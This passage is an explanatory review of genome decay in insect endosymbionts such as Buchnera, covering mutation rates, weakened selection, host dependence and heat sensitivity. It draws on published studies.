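Itoh and colleagues argued in 2002 that the main cause was a higher mutation rate. They compared the complete genomes of Buchnera and of a single-celled organism's mitochondrion with those of their close relatives. Amino acids had changed about twice as fast in the endosymbionts, and the increase was similar in genes with very different functions, as would be expected from a higher mutation rate, which affects every gene. They concluded that neither the ratchet nor the spread of slightly harmful mutations was enough to explain the faster change, though they did not rule out some weakening of selection.

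Two years later, *A phylogenomic study of endosymbiotic bacteria* (2004) reported that the increase did vary among genes, in a way related to what host and bacterium need from each other. It concluded that selection among hosts had slowed both gene loss and changes in gene sequences. A higher mutation rate alone would not produce this pattern.

Later comparisons of silent and protein-changing mutations suggest that both more frequent mutation and weaker selection contribute, but estimates of their effects differ. *Genome-Wide Functional Divergence after the Symbiosis of Proteobacteria with Insects* compared the genomes of two Buchnera strains with those of E. coli and Salmonella, which separated from each other at about the same time as the two strains did. A typical Buchnera gene had about 5.1 times as many protein-changing mutations and 3.3 times as many silent ones as in the E. coli and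 Salmonella pair. If silent changes reflect the mutation rate, more frequent mutation accounts for a 3.3-fold increase in protein-changing mutations, and weaker selection multiplies that by about 1.5.

*Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* used the same pairs of species but found a much larger effect of weak selection. For each gene, it divided the endosymbionts' dN/dS by that of the free-living bacteria. The typical result was 5.8 for Buchnera, 4.2 for Baumannia, 6.0 for Blochmannia and 6.4 for Wigglesworthia, but only 1.65 for Blattabacterium, an endosymbiont of cockroaches.

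Silent changes are an imperfect clock. Over tens of millions of years, a second mutation at the same place can hide the first. *Chance and necessity* checked for this with a more closely related pair of Buchnera genomes, and the result did not change. Selection in E. coli favors some codons over others, so it removes some silent mutations too. Weaker selection in Buchnera could therefore also explain some of its threefold increase in silent changes.

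An experiment can separate the two causes more clearly. Of the two lines of E. coli that lost DNA under severe bottlenecks, line B acquired mutations in five repair genes and had 1,268 mutations in all, while line A acquired a mutation in only one repair gene and had 723 in all. But radical changes, in which the new amino acid differs from the old one in charge, polarity or volume, made up a similar share of the amino acid changes in both lines, at 80 percent in line A and 78 percent in line B.

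In E. coli that grew with much milder bottlenecks, 57 percent of the amino acid changes were radical, but only one of the 12 changes that had spread to every cell was radical. Twelve is a small sample, and this experiment ran for only 561 generations, about a tenth as long as the other. Still, poor repair seems to have increased the number of mutations, while drift determined how damaging the surviving ones were.

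### Why some endosymbionts mutate faster than others

Endosymbionts often differ more from each other than from free-living bacteria in how fast their genes change, and the mutation rate seems to matter more for the differences among endosymbionts. In *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, Silva and Santos-Garcia (2015) used the ages of insect groups to calculate how fast the genes of nine lineages had changed, five of which are in the table.

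| Endosymbiont | Age of the partnership in millions of years | Genes for copying and repairing DNA | Silent changes per site per billion years | Protein-changing changes per site per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulcia, in sharpshooters | 260 to 280 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Portiera, in the whitefly Aleurodicus floccissimus | more than 250 | 13 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| Portiera, in the whitefly Bemisia tabaci | more than 250 | 5 | 13 | 0.95 |
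| Baumannia, in sharpshooters | at least 50 | 26 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Blochmannia floridanus, in carpenter ants | about 40 | 18 | 89 | 7.9 |

Silent changes were about 600 times as frequent in Blochmannia floridanus as in Sulcia, and protein-changing ones about 140 times as frequent. Across the nine lineages, the two rates were almost perfectly correlated (r² = 0.98). Since selection barely affects silent changes, most of this variation must come from differences in how many mutations arise per year. *Genome Evolution in the Primary Endosymbiont of Whiteflies* reaches the same conclusion about four lineages of Portiera, which evolve at different speeds but have nearly the same dN/dS.

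The number of repair genes did not predict the rates. Baumannia and Blochmannia have the most repair genes of the bacteria compared, but they are among the fastest to change. Silva and Santos-Garcia think generation time may explain more, because a bacterium that divides less often copies its DNA less often and makes fewer errors per year. Blochmannia floridanus lives in an ant that is active all year, and it changes somewhat faster than Blochmannia pennsylvanicus, whose host is dormant in winter. Nobody has good figures for how often these bacteria divide, so this explanation remains a suggestion.

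Repair does seem to matter among close relatives. The Portiera of Bemisia tabaci has lost many repair genes that other Portiera keep, and silent changes are more than four times as frequent in it as in the slowest lineage. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, studied Sodalis bacteria that had entered the feather lice of doves many times. These endosymbionts started out with almost the same genes and do the same job in similar hosts, so fewer other differences confuse the comparison. In a subset of the lineages, those that had lost more of their genes for repair, recombination and copying had changed more. The share of these genes that each lineage had kept accounted for 79 percent of the variation in how far its DNA had changed.

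A direct measurement of Buchnera's mutation rate would help a lot. In free-living bacteria, researchers grow a colony from a single cell, start the next colony from one of its cells, and repeat this many times. Selection has little chance to act, so they can sequence the final genomes and count nearly all the mutations that arose. This method doesn't work for Buchnera because it cannot form colonies in a dish.

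The two explanations are also connected. Selection can lower a species' mutation rate only until the benefit of lowering it further is too small to outweigh drift. *An Unbiased Genome-Wide View of the Mutation Rate and Spectrum* explains that this limit depends on effective population size. A small population may therefore be the original cause of both problems, since it weakens selection on each gene and also allows DNA repair to deteriorate.

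The evidence now favours two causes for the faster evolution of endosymbionts. Weaker selection accounts for the excess of protein-changing mutations and for the unstable RNA, and more mutations per year account for much of the increase in silent changes. Their relative importance is still uncertain and probably differs between lineages. In their 2015 review, Martínez-Cano and colleagues called the ratchet one of the most widely accepted explanations for genome reduction in bacteria that live in hosts, but considered the mechanisms far from established.

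### Why most old lineages have not collapsed

The microbiologist Paul Baumann, who worked with Moran on Buchnera, was sceptical of her 1996 paper's argument that harmful mutations were building up, because aphids and their bacteria seemed to be doing well. Moran told Sridhar that she thought he later changed his mind. But his objection still needs an answer, because Buchnera has lived in aphids for about 150 million years and Sulcia has lasted even longer in its hosts.

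Allen and colleagues proposed that selection becomes stronger as damage accumulates. They studied Riesia, an endosymbiont of the lice that live on humans and chimpanzees. The closest relatives of these lice, which live on monkeys, carry an unrelated bacterium. Riesia must therefore have arrived after the two groups of lice split about 25 million years ago, but before human head lice and pubic lice split some 13 million years ago. It is one of the youngest such partnerships that biologists have dated.

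Riesia is also changing very fast. Its 16S gene changes at 19 to 34 percent of its positions per 50 million years, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Buchnera and most other old endosymbionts. Across the endosymbionts that Allen and colleagues compared, the age of the partnership accounted for 78 percent of the variation in this rate, which levelled off after about 100 million years.

Their explanation is that harmful mutations may do more damage in combination than separately. A bacterium with few mutations can tolerate another, but selection removes a heavily damaged bacterium that gains one. This amounts to raising s in Haigh's formula. If s rises from 0.02 to 0.05 while U stays at 0.1, the best group in a population of 1,000 grows from about 7 genomes to 135, and the ratchet slows down.

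The data fit this account but also fit others. Allen and colleagues had no estimates of effective population size, and they acknowledge that the fast-changing endosymbionts may have smaller populations. The pattern could also arise if the lineages that decayed fastest died out or other bacteria replaced them, so that the old lineages that remain are those that had always changed slowly.

A more serious problem is that silent changes were also much rarer in most of the old partnerships, which stronger selection on proteins would not cause. Silva and Santos-Garcia found this by separating silent from protein-changing mutations, which biologists cannot do with the ribosomal RNA gene that Allen and colleagues used. Sulcia, the slowest of all, also had an unusually high dN/dS of about 0.30, whereas stronger selection should lower it. Old endosymbionts may last partly because they divide slowly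 and so acquire few mutations. Silva and Santos-Garcia suggest that insects may have evolved to slow the bacteria down, or to supply them with repair enzymes, since a host benefits if its endosymbiont's genome stays intact.

Evidence from feather lice gives some support to Allen and colleagues. Boyd and colleagues found that dN/dS was lower in the lice's endosymbiont lineages whose DNA had changed most, which suggests that selection had become more effective in those lineages. Boyd and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A bacterium that has just moved into a host may go through a burst of useful changes to its proteins, after which selection mostly preserves those proteins. Or a cell with a smaller genome may carry more copies of that genome, which could weaken the effect of bottlenecks.

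Selection also seems to prevent repair from failing completely. The genes mutM and mutY protect against the same kind of mutation, and nearly all the louse endosymbionts have lost one of them. None has lost both, which would raise the mutation rate 25 to 75 times as much as losing one does.

### Coping with damaged proteins

Endosymbionts can also reduce the harm that mutations do. A protein has to fold into a particular shape to work, and many harmful mutations make it fold badly. The chaperonin GroEL helps other proteins fold and can refold damaged ones. It makes up about 10 percent of the protein in Buchnera (Fares, Barrio and colleagues, 2002, *The Evolution of the Heat-Shock Protein GroEL from Buchnera*), and other insect endosymbionts also make large amounts of it.

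Moran suggested in 1996 that large amounts of chaperonin might compensate for the accumulated mutations. She credits the idea to Liz Waters, a colleague who worked on similar proteins in plants. She told Sridhar that later studies of plants, flies and bacteria showed that large amounts of chaperonin can mask amino acid changes that would otherwise be harmful.

If Buchnera depends on GroEL in this way, selection should protect the GroEL gene more than most others. Fares and colleagues compared the gene in ten Buchnera strains and four free-living bacteria and found strong purifying selection at almost 98 percent of its codons. At another 1.6 percent, amino acids had changed more often than expected by chance, and several of these sites are close to where GroEL binds the proteins it folds. They conclude that selection favoured these changes, but they inferred this from the sequences and did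 not test whether the altered GroEL folds other proteins better. An earlier experiment had shown that Buchnera's GroEL still works in E. coli whose own GroEL gene is defective.

*Chance and necessity* found unusually strong selection on the genes for GroEL and two related proteins in several endosymbionts. The hosts of these endosymbionts eat different foods, so a role in feeding the host cannot explain why selection preserved the genes.

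A chaperonin does not remove mutations, and it may even allow more to accumulate. In the earlier example with 10 million genomes, suppose GroEL halves the harm of each mutation, so that s falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The best group then shrinks from about 67,000 genomes to about 450, as it would if the mutation rate doubled. Because each mutation does less damage, selection removes fewer of them, and the bacterium increasingly needs large amounts of GroEL to keep its other proteins working.

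## How do host and bacterium become unable to part?

A partner is dependent if it cannot survive or reproduce alone, and it has degenerated if it works less well than its ancestors did. Buchnera is dependent because it cannot live outside aphids, and it has degenerated in that many of its proteins and RNA molecules are less stable than those of its free-living relatives. Old endosymbionts usually show both dependence and degeneration, but either can occur without the other.

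### Telling dependence from degeneration

The two lines of E. coli that evolved under severe bottlenecks accumulated many damaging mutations, but they did not become dependent and still grew in the laboratory without a host.

According to Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, the giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives on the sea floor, cannot live without the bacteria that feed it. But each generation of worms picks up the bacteria from the environment, and the bacteria have kept their independence.

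Dependence can also vary within one kind of partnership. The single-celled organism Paramecium bursaria carries green algae called Chlorella inside it. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) compared different pairings of the two and found that the partners needed each other in some pairings but could live apart in others.

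In endosymbionts like Buchnera, dependence and degeneration reinforce each other. Harmful mutations accumulate in a bacterium that cannot leave its host, and some of them disable genes it would need to live elsewhere. If the host evolves a way to compensate for a damaged function, purifying selection no longer preserves the bacterium's remaining genes for that function, and the bacterium can lose those too.

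### What the host builds and what it gives up

Mealybugs and psyllids, two groups of sap-feeding insects, have taken over much of their bacteria's work. Bennett and Moran report that the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their own outer layers. The insects have genes for these functions that are highly active in the bacteriocytes.

The aphid has also evolved traits that are useful only with Buchnera. Cells in the embryo start to become bacteriocytes before any bacteria reach them. Enzymes in these cells carry out steps that complement Buchnera's pathways for making amino acids, and an altered transport protein slows Buchnera's production of essential amino acids when they build up. Another aphid protein ends up inside the Buchnera cells. Its gene came from a different bacterium, and biologists did not know its function in 2015.

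Aphids have lost many of the immune genes that other insects use against the broad group of bacteria that includes Buchnera. These losses may have made it easier for Buchnera to settle in aphids, though it is uncertain which happened first. Aphids are now susceptible to some bacterial infections they pick up while feeding.

The aphid needs Buchnera for more than nutrition. Females without Buchnera produce few or no young even when their food contains enough nutrients. Heat and antibiotics, the usual ways of removing the bacteria, might harm the aphids directly, but females that lose their Buchnera in old age have the same problem.

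Bennett and Moran explain aphids' dependence on Buchnera by the mutations that aphids have accumulated over 150 million years. A mutation that would disrupt an embryo's development without Buchnera does no harm while Buchnera is always present, so selection does not remove it. They call this dependence addiction and argue that a host can come to need even a harmful microbe, as some hosts have come to need Wolbachia.

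### Amoebae that came to need an infection

Biologists have watched a host become dependent on bacteria in the laboratory. Kwang Jeon and Joan Lorch reported in 1967 that unknown bacteria had infected a strain of Amoeba proteus, a large single-celled organism. The bacteria were harmful at first but became harmless, and the surviving strain, called xD, carried about 42,000 of them per cell. Jeon's group later infected healthy amoebae with bacteria from xD. After 18 months, or about 200 cell generations, the new hosts could no longer live without the bacteria.

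To test whether the amoebae depended on their bacteria, Lorch and Jeon removed the bacteria by growing the amoebae at 26.5 °C, a temperature the bacteria do not survive (*Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, 1980). The amoebae died too. Heat alone could not explain the deaths, because amoebae that had never carried the bacteria grow well at about that temperature. Lorch and Jeon could rescue the deprived amoebae only if they injected fresh bacteria early enough.

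They then moved nuclei, which hold most of a cell's genes, between amoebae. A nucleus from an amoeba deprived of its bacteria still worked in a normal cell, but a fresh nucleus could not save a deprived cell. The irreversible damage was therefore in the rest of the cell, where the bacteria had lived.

Dependence can develop even faster. Ahn and Park (1985) found that newly infected amoebae came to depend on the bacteria within 50 days. At the rate of division in the earlier experiment, that is fewer than 20 cell generations, which leaves little time for new mutations to arise and spread. It seems more likely that the amoebae changed which genes they used. In another experiment, nuclei from uninfected amoebae took on traits typical of the infected strain after a few divisions in infected cells.

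One such change seemed at first to explain the dependence. In *Evidence for Symbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997) found that infected amoebae had stopped using their gene for an essential enzyme but kept about half the normal activity of that enzyme. They proposed that the bacteria had switched off the gene and now supplied the enzyme themselves.

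Later experiments ruled this out. The remaining activity came from a second amoeba gene for the same enzyme, and it stayed at the same level after the bacteria were gone. Adding the enzyme's product to the water did not save amoebae that had lost their bacteria. These experiments did not identify what made the bacteria essential.

The same mistake could occur with other partnerships, because biologists often infer who depends on whom by listing the genes that one partner lacks and the other has. In the amoebae, biologists used this reasoning to infer a plausible exchange that was not taking place.

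### Which hosts become dependent?

To look for a general pattern, Fisher and colleagues collected 378 measurements from 84 studies in which researchers had compared hosts with and without their bacteria. The data cover 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. For each one, Fisher and colleagues calculated how much worse the host did without its bacteria:

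drop = (performance with bacteria − performance without) / performance with bacteria × 100

Performance usually meant the number of young, survival or body size. A drop of 0 percent means the host does just as well without the bacterium, and 100 percent means it fails completely.

| Bacteria removed | Average drop in the host's performance |
|---|---|
| Inherited from parents | 52 percent |
| Picked up from the environment or unrelated hosts | 21 percent |
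| Suppliers of nutrients | 43 percent |
| Defenders against parasites or disease | 28 percent |
| Inherited suppliers of nutrients | 61 percent |
| Suppliers of nutrients picked up from outside | 19 percent |

These averages fit the idea that a host evolves to rely on whatever is present in every generation. A host always needs food but needs protection only when enemies are around. The comparison between nutrition and defence is the less reliable of the two, because the measured benefit of a defensive bacterium depends on how many enemies the experimenters introduce.

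The statistical evidence that inheritance has an effect is reasonable but not overwhelming. After accounting for how closely the hosts are related, Fisher and colleagues estimated a difference of 39 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 68 points in the expected direction to 9 points in the opposite direction. The interval excluded zero in only some of their further checks. This kind of comparison also cannot show whether inheritance leads to dependence or whether dependent hosts evolve more reliable ways of passing on their bacteria.

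There are also clear exceptions. The tubeworm depends on bacteria from its surroundings, and some aphids inherit a defensive bacterium called Regiella but do just as well without it.

The same data allow a rough test of whether dependence and degeneration go together. Inherited bacteria had much smaller genomes than the others. Fisher and colleagues also report that, among inherited bacteria, hosts depended more on those with smaller genomes, but they had data for only about a dozen such partnerships, and the interval for this link includes zero.

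They also did not find that hosts depended more on older partners in the 54 partnerships whose age they could estimate. One possible reason is that a host can become fully dependent within months, as the amoebae did. Its dependence is then already at 100 percent and cannot increase, even if the bacterium keeps losing genes.

### Contingent irreversibility

*The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes events in which units that once reproduced alone became able to do so only as parts of something larger, as when bacteria became mitochondria. A unit that has reproduced inside a larger whole for long enough may lose the ability to reproduce alone. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. The loss is contingent because it may have little to do with the advantage that brought the units together.

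The idea explains why a partnership can outlast its original benefit. Aphids need Buchnera during development, for example, but the partnership presumably did not begin because it helped embryos grow normally.

Partners that cannot part may still have conflicting interests. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count a group as a new kind of organism only if it meets two separate conditions, mutual dependence and a near-absence of conflict. Buchnera and its aphid meet both. Melipona bees in a colony need each other but still have substantial conflicts. Some aphids that live in colonies have little conflict but can manage without each other. West and colleagues judge that human societies meet neither condition.

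Contingent irreversibility is hard to test by itself because it describes an outcome more than a mechanism. If partners that had already lost essential functions often returned to independent life, that would count against it. Drew, Stevens and King (2021), in *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*, report that helpful microbes have returned to living freely more often than they have become parasites. They give the example of the bacterial group Actinobacteria, some of which abandoned their ant hosts.

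Unlike Buchnera, the bacteria that left their hosts had presumably kept the genes they needed to live outside. Hosts can occasionally leave the partnership too. Bennett and Moran mention one subfamily of leafhoppers that may have lost its symbionts after switching from phloem sap to other plant tissue. The evidence therefore supports irreversibility for partners that have lost a great deal, but not for symbiosis in general.

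### The Black Queen hypothesis

In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed that a cell might benefit from losing a function that takes resources to perform but also helps its neighbours. The cell saves those resources and keeps the benefit for as long as enough neighbours go on performing the function. The marine bacterium Prochlorococcus, for example, lacks an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic, and relies on other microbes to remove it from the water.

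The Black Queen Hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid ending up with. Once only a few cells still perform a function, they have to keep it, because no other cell would supply it. The other cells now depend on them, even though each benefited from losing the function.

Morris and colleagues had free-living microbes in mind, but a similar argument applies to a bacterium whose host supplies an amino acid. As with selfish mutations, a small saving in resources greatly improves a gene-loss mutation's chance of taking over a large population but hardly matters in a very small one. The Black Queen hypothesis should therefore explain gene loss better in large populations, such as those of a bacterium that has only recently begun to live with a host, than in Buchnera today.

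Biologists can test the hypothesis directly, because it predicts that a cell that has lost the function should grow faster than its relatives when a neighbour supplies the product, and worse when none does. Koskiniemi and colleagues' experiments with Salmonella showed that losing genes can be beneficial, but not whether the benefit depended on a neighbour's help. The hypothesis also doesn't explain harmful mutations in the genes that Buchnera still uses, because making an unstable protein saves a cell no resources.

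Dependence can arise in much the same way even when losing genes saves the cell nothing. Deacon (2022) argues in *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution* that degeneration under relaxed selection probably helps to bind separate units into larger ones. The aphid Cinara cedri, which needs both Buchnera and a second bacterium, Serratia symbiotica, could have come to depend on both by either route. A newly arrived symbiont can usually make many of the same nutrients as the old one. Once either bacterium loses the genes for one of these nutrients, the other becomes the only supplier. In Cinara cedri, Buchnera has lost several of its genes for making amino acids, and Serratia has kept them.

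### The evolutionary rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran's theory adds degeneration to this account. In a process they call the evolutionary rabbit hole, genetic drift damages the bacterium, and selection within the host sometimes favours selfish bacteria. Because the host cannot do without the bacterium, selection favours host mutations that compensate for the damage or restrain the bacteria. The compensation then allows the bacterium to degenerate further.

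This can end in a dependency trap, where the partners can't separate even if the partnership is now bad for them, because they have lost functions they would need to live apart. Drew and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test whether symbionts benefit from these partnerships, and that some hosts may be exploiting their symbionts.

The theory explains why inherited, helpful bacteria have smaller genomes than bacteria that cause disease, even those that also live only in hosts. A host gains nothing by evolving to support bacteria that make it sick, so those bacteria have to keep more of their own functions. The theory also explains why hosts have so much machinery for supporting bacteria that supposedly help them. Aphids and grain weevils appear to control their bacteria with peptides that resemble the ones insects use to kill germs, as one would expect if the interests of host and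 bacteria still differ.

An old endosymbiont with an intact genome would be strong evidence against the theory if it had passed only through mothers and never exchanged DNA. The earthworm bacterium Verminephrobacter is an old inherited symbiont whose genome has not shrunk, but it comes from both parents and still takes up foreign DNA. Bennett and Moran expect bacteria like this to escape genome reduction.

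They also predict that each host lineage adapts to the particular defects of its own bacteria. If so, bacteria from one lineage should often do badly in another, and crosses between host populations should have problems because the populations' genes no longer match. Researchers could test this by moving bacteria between related hosts.

It is harder to show that a host would now be better off without the partnership, because nobody can compare today's aphids with aphids that carry an undamaged ancestral Buchnera. Bennett and Moran also acknowledge that most obligate partnerships in insects are millions of years old, so these groups must usually have gained species faster than they lost them. A host lineage can be stuck with a deteriorating partner and still do well for a very long time.

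### New partnerships in the laboratory

Experiments can now recreate the beginning of a partnership between host and bacterium. In *Reconstructing the Early Evolution of Insect-Bacterial Mutualism through Natural Symbiotic Systems*, Koga and Wang review a series of such experiments on the stinkbug *Plautia stali*, which needs bacteria in a gut organ to develop normally. When researchers replaced these bacteria with ordinary *E. coli*, a few of the insects still became fertile adults.

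Koga and colleagues then passed E. coli with an unusually high mutation rate through many generations of stinkbugs. In several separate lines, the bacteria evolved to help the insects, and many more insects survived to adulthood. In a 2022 paper, the team traced the change to a control system that E. coli uses to choose among carbon sources. A single mutation in this system was enough to make the original E. coli helpful to the insects. The evolved bacteria also grew more slowly and no longer swam, as is common in natural insect symbionts.

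Experiments published in 2026 explained part of the benefit. The evolved bacteria made less of an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid tryptophan, so more tryptophan accumulated. Disabling tnaA, the gene for this enzyme, was enough to make E. coli helpful. So was disabling metJ, which normally limits production of another amino acid, methionine. Disabling both genes did not produce a correspondingly larger benefit.

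None of these changes gave E. coli a new function. Soil bacteria may also be able to help an insect before any partnership exists, since researchers have found free-living relatives of the stinkbug's symbionts that support its normal development.

But the bacteria that live most successfully in a host aren't always the ones that help it most. In another 2026 experiment, one of the evolved E. coli lines displaced the stinkbug's natural symbionts, although it helped the insect less than they did.

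In 2024, Gabriel Giger and colleagues studied an earlier stage by injecting bacteria into a fungus, Rhizopus microsporus, that did not already carry any. E. coli failed to establish itself because the fungus walled off the parts of its cells that contained the bacteria. Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica, which lives naturally in other strains of the fungus, passed into a small share of the new host's spores. In each generation, the researchers selected the spores that carried bacteria. The fungus at first did much worse with the bacteria than without them, but this disadvantage shrank sharply as the fungus acquired mutations.

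The fungus did not need its new bacteria, and the partnership lasted because the researchers kept selecting for it. The stinkbug already depended on a symbiont, so E. coli took over a role that earlier bacteria had made essential. The E. coli itself can still grow outside the insect, since a strain with one disabled gene grows in a dish. In both cases, a few mutations made the partners more compatible, but neither reproduced the long loss of genes that prevents Buchnera from living outside the aphid.

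## What can the partnership no longer do when conditions change?

An insect with an obligate endosymbiont can live only where its bacterium can. Heat is the best-tested limit. A temperature that kills many of the bacteria may leave the insect alive but almost infertile.

Heat makes proteins lose their shape and clump together. Most random changes to a protein's amino acids make it less stable when hot, and drift has let many such changes accumulate in endosymbionts. Moran (2016), in *When Obligate Partners Melt Down*, gives this as the reason their proteins "easily melt".

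### A single missing letter

Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007), in *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, found one mutation in Buchnera that largely determines whether a pea aphid can reproduce after a few hours of heat. The mutation affects ibpA, a gene for a small protein that binds to other proteins as they unfold. The binding seems to keep them from clumping until chaperones can refold them.

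The mutation is in the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell's machinery attaches to start using the gene. In hot conditions, the machinery recognises two short sequences in this promoter, which have to be the right distance apart. The gap between them includes a run of 11 adenines, the DNA letter A. The mutation deletes one, shortening the gap from 13 letters to 12. In E. coli, promoters of this kind have gaps of 13 to 15 letters.

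Dunbar and colleagues discovered the mutation by comparing gene activity in three aphid lines at 20 °C and about 35 °C. In two of the lines, heat raised the activity of Buchnera's ibpA gene 25- to 42-fold. In the third, which had the deletion, heat had no significant effect on it. For their main tests they used lines descended from a single female, so the aphids' own genes were nearly identical. A search of the whole Buchnera genome found no difference between the two most closely compared lines except the deleted letter.

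They then heated two-day-old aphids to about 35 °C for four hours and raised them at 20 °C. An aphid that falls from its plant onto hot ground may experience similar heat.

| Measure | Aphids whose Buchnera has the long version (11 adenines) | Aphids whose Buchnera has the short version (10 adenines) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction after heat | Almost all had young | Most had none |
| Buchnera in adults after heat, compared with unheated aphids | About 30 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
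| Adult weight after heat, compared with unheated aphids | 80 percent | Less than 40 percent |
| Time from adulthood to first young at a constant 15 °C | Usually more than 48 hours | Usually less than 48 hours |
| Young per day at a constant 15 °C or 20 °C | Fewer | More |

The harm is much larger than the benefit, which a smaller first experiment at 20 °C did not detect. Dunbar and colleagues do not know exactly how the short version helps in cool conditions. The short version reduces the use of ibpA even at 15 °C, and a similar protein appears to slow the growth of E. coli when the cell makes more than it needs. The ibpA protein may likewise interfere with healthy proteins.

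### Damage or adaptation?

The short version took over twice in Dunbar and colleagues' laboratory colonies, which had lived at a steady 20 °C for years. *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* (Burke, Mclaughlin and colleagues, 2010) estimates that it takes over about once in every 700 Buchnera replications under such conditions. Deletions of this kind arise much less often, so selection must have helped the mutation spread.

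The mutation's frequency in the wild also suggests that it is sometimes useful. Dunbar and colleagues found it in 13 percent of their field samples, and in about a fifth of those from some places. They found it in Wisconsin and New York but not in their samples from Arizona and Utah. If the mutation were always harmful and persisted only because it kept arising, its frequency would settle at about the mutation rate divided by the loss in reproduction (μ/s), as in Martínez-Cano and colleagues' model of gene loss. To stay at a frequency of 10 percent while reducing reproduction by 10 percent, the mutation would have to arise about once in every 100 aphid generations. Dunbar and colleagues consider this rate improbably high for a single mutation.

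The benefit is probably uncommon in nature, though. Burke and colleagues found that the short version keeps reappearing in wild populations but seldom becomes common. It is also rarer in aphids that carry optional bacteria. They suggest that these infections stress the aphid, making a working ibpA response more valuable.

An aphid line with the short version does better while the weather stays cool, but a single hot day can prevent most of its reproduction. Selection favours whichever version works better in current conditions, even if the other would be safer later.

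### Replacing an aphid's Buchnera

In 2015 Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun tested Buchnera's role more directly by giving one line of pea aphids the Buchnera of another. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Always and Forever*, researchers in Japan had discovered that Buchnera spends a short time outside the mother's cells on its way to an embryo, and Moran and Yun realised they might be able to replace the bacteria at that stage.

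Researchers kept aphids at 35 °C for four hours to reduce the numbers of their heat-sensitive Buchnera, then injected Buchnera from a heat-tolerant line. The new bacteria replaced the old ones and passed to later generations. According to Moran, the aphids then recovered their ability to perform well after heat.

This shows that changing the Buchnera can change an aphid's heat tolerance, because the aphid's own genes stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about ibpA specifically, since Buchnera from separate aphid lines can differ at many places in their genomes. The main evidence for ibpA comes from Dunbar and colleagues' lines, whose Buchnera differed by one letter of DNA.

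Bennett and Moran predicted that each host lineage adapts to the particular defects of its own bacteria. In the replacement, Buchnera from another line worked well enough in its new host, but both lines belonged to the same species. Moran planned to try the exchange between two aphid species next, which would be a stronger test of the prediction.

### How widespread is the limit?

Several other insects seem to tolerate more heat than their bacteria do. *No Evidence of Bacterial Symbionts Influencing Host Specificity in Aphis gossypii Glover* reports that Buchnera numbers in the cotton aphid peaked at 25 °C and fell to about a tenth of the peak above 30 °C. Bennett and Moran write that the heat tolerance of carpenter ants depends on that of their endosymbiont, Blochmannia.

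Moran describes an experiment by Kikuchi and colleagues on the southern green stinkbug, which keeps its essential bacteria in its gut. A small rise in average temperature severely reduced the bacteria and disrupted the insect's development. Antibiotics had the same effects, which suggests the heat harmed the stinkbug mainly by killing its bacteria. Field researchers had already recorded the species moving north within Japan.

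Bacteria with badly eroded genomes are not always the first to die in the heat. *Transcription dynamics of heat-shock proteins (Hsps) and endosymbiont titres* reports that heat treatment had relatively little effect on the numbers of Portiera, the obligate endosymbiont of the whitefly Bemisia tabaci, while three other bacteria declined at 44 °C. This whitefly's Portiera has lost many repair genes, and its genome changes quickly. The surviving Portiera may still have supplied less to the whitefly, which bacterial counts would not show.

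Direct tests in aphids are also few. Tougeron and Iltis's *Impact of heat stress on the fitness outcomes of symbiotic infection* combined 18 studies of three aphid species, but only 20 of its 410 comparisons, from three studies, concerned different versions of Buchnera, and the rest concerned optional bacteria. Kucuk and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Buchnera's sensitivity to heat probably limits where aphids live. The laboratory evidence makes this likely, but an aphid's range also depends on its food plants, its enemies and its own heat tolerance.

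### Why Buchnera adapts poorly

Buchnera has lost most of a free-living bacterium's ability to respond to heat by changing which genes it uses. Dunbar and colleagues cite an experiment on another aphid species in which heat increased the activity of only five heat-shock genes in Buchnera, controlled by four promoters. Buchnera also makes as much GroEL in normal conditions as E. coli does during extreme heat, according to Bennett and Moran. That helps it cope with its damaged proteins, but probably leaves it little capacity to respond when heat damages more of them.

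Old endosymbionts may respond poorly to other threats as well. The Max Planck Society's *Insect symbioses are surprisingly fragile* describes a beetle invaded by the bacterium Sodalis. The beetle mounted a strong immune response, but its original endosymbiont was too specialised to respond.

Buchnera also cannot easily replace the genes it has lost. Many bacteria can acquire a useful gene from another species, but Buchnera genomes show no sign of gene uptake or recombination over more than 100 million years. New variation has to come from mutations in the remaining genes. Mirchandani and colleagues put the effective population size at 10 to 20, which implies that one aphid usually contains few variants for selection to act on.

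The same problem can limit what an insect eats. Bennett and Moran describe aphids that live in galls, which are swellings they cause on plants. The sap in galls is probably richer in some nutrients, so selection no longer preserved Buchnera's genes for making them. In some of these aphids, Buchnera has lost those genes. Those aphids now have to get the nutrients from their food and may be unable to return to plants that lack them.

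### Variation that remains

Buchnera can still adapt in some ways. The ibpA mutation lets an aphid population adjust to cool conditions, and Dunbar and colleagues speculate that it may be reversible. Bacteria often miscopy long runs of the same letter, so a lost adenine could return. They saw the long version become the short one twice, but reported no change in the other direction. In all six aphid species they compared, Buchnera has a run of adenines at this site, although much of the surrounding DNA has changed beyond recognition. They suggest that selection may have preserved the run because it allows quick changes in heat tolerance. A simpler possible explanation is that the run makes the promoter work well.

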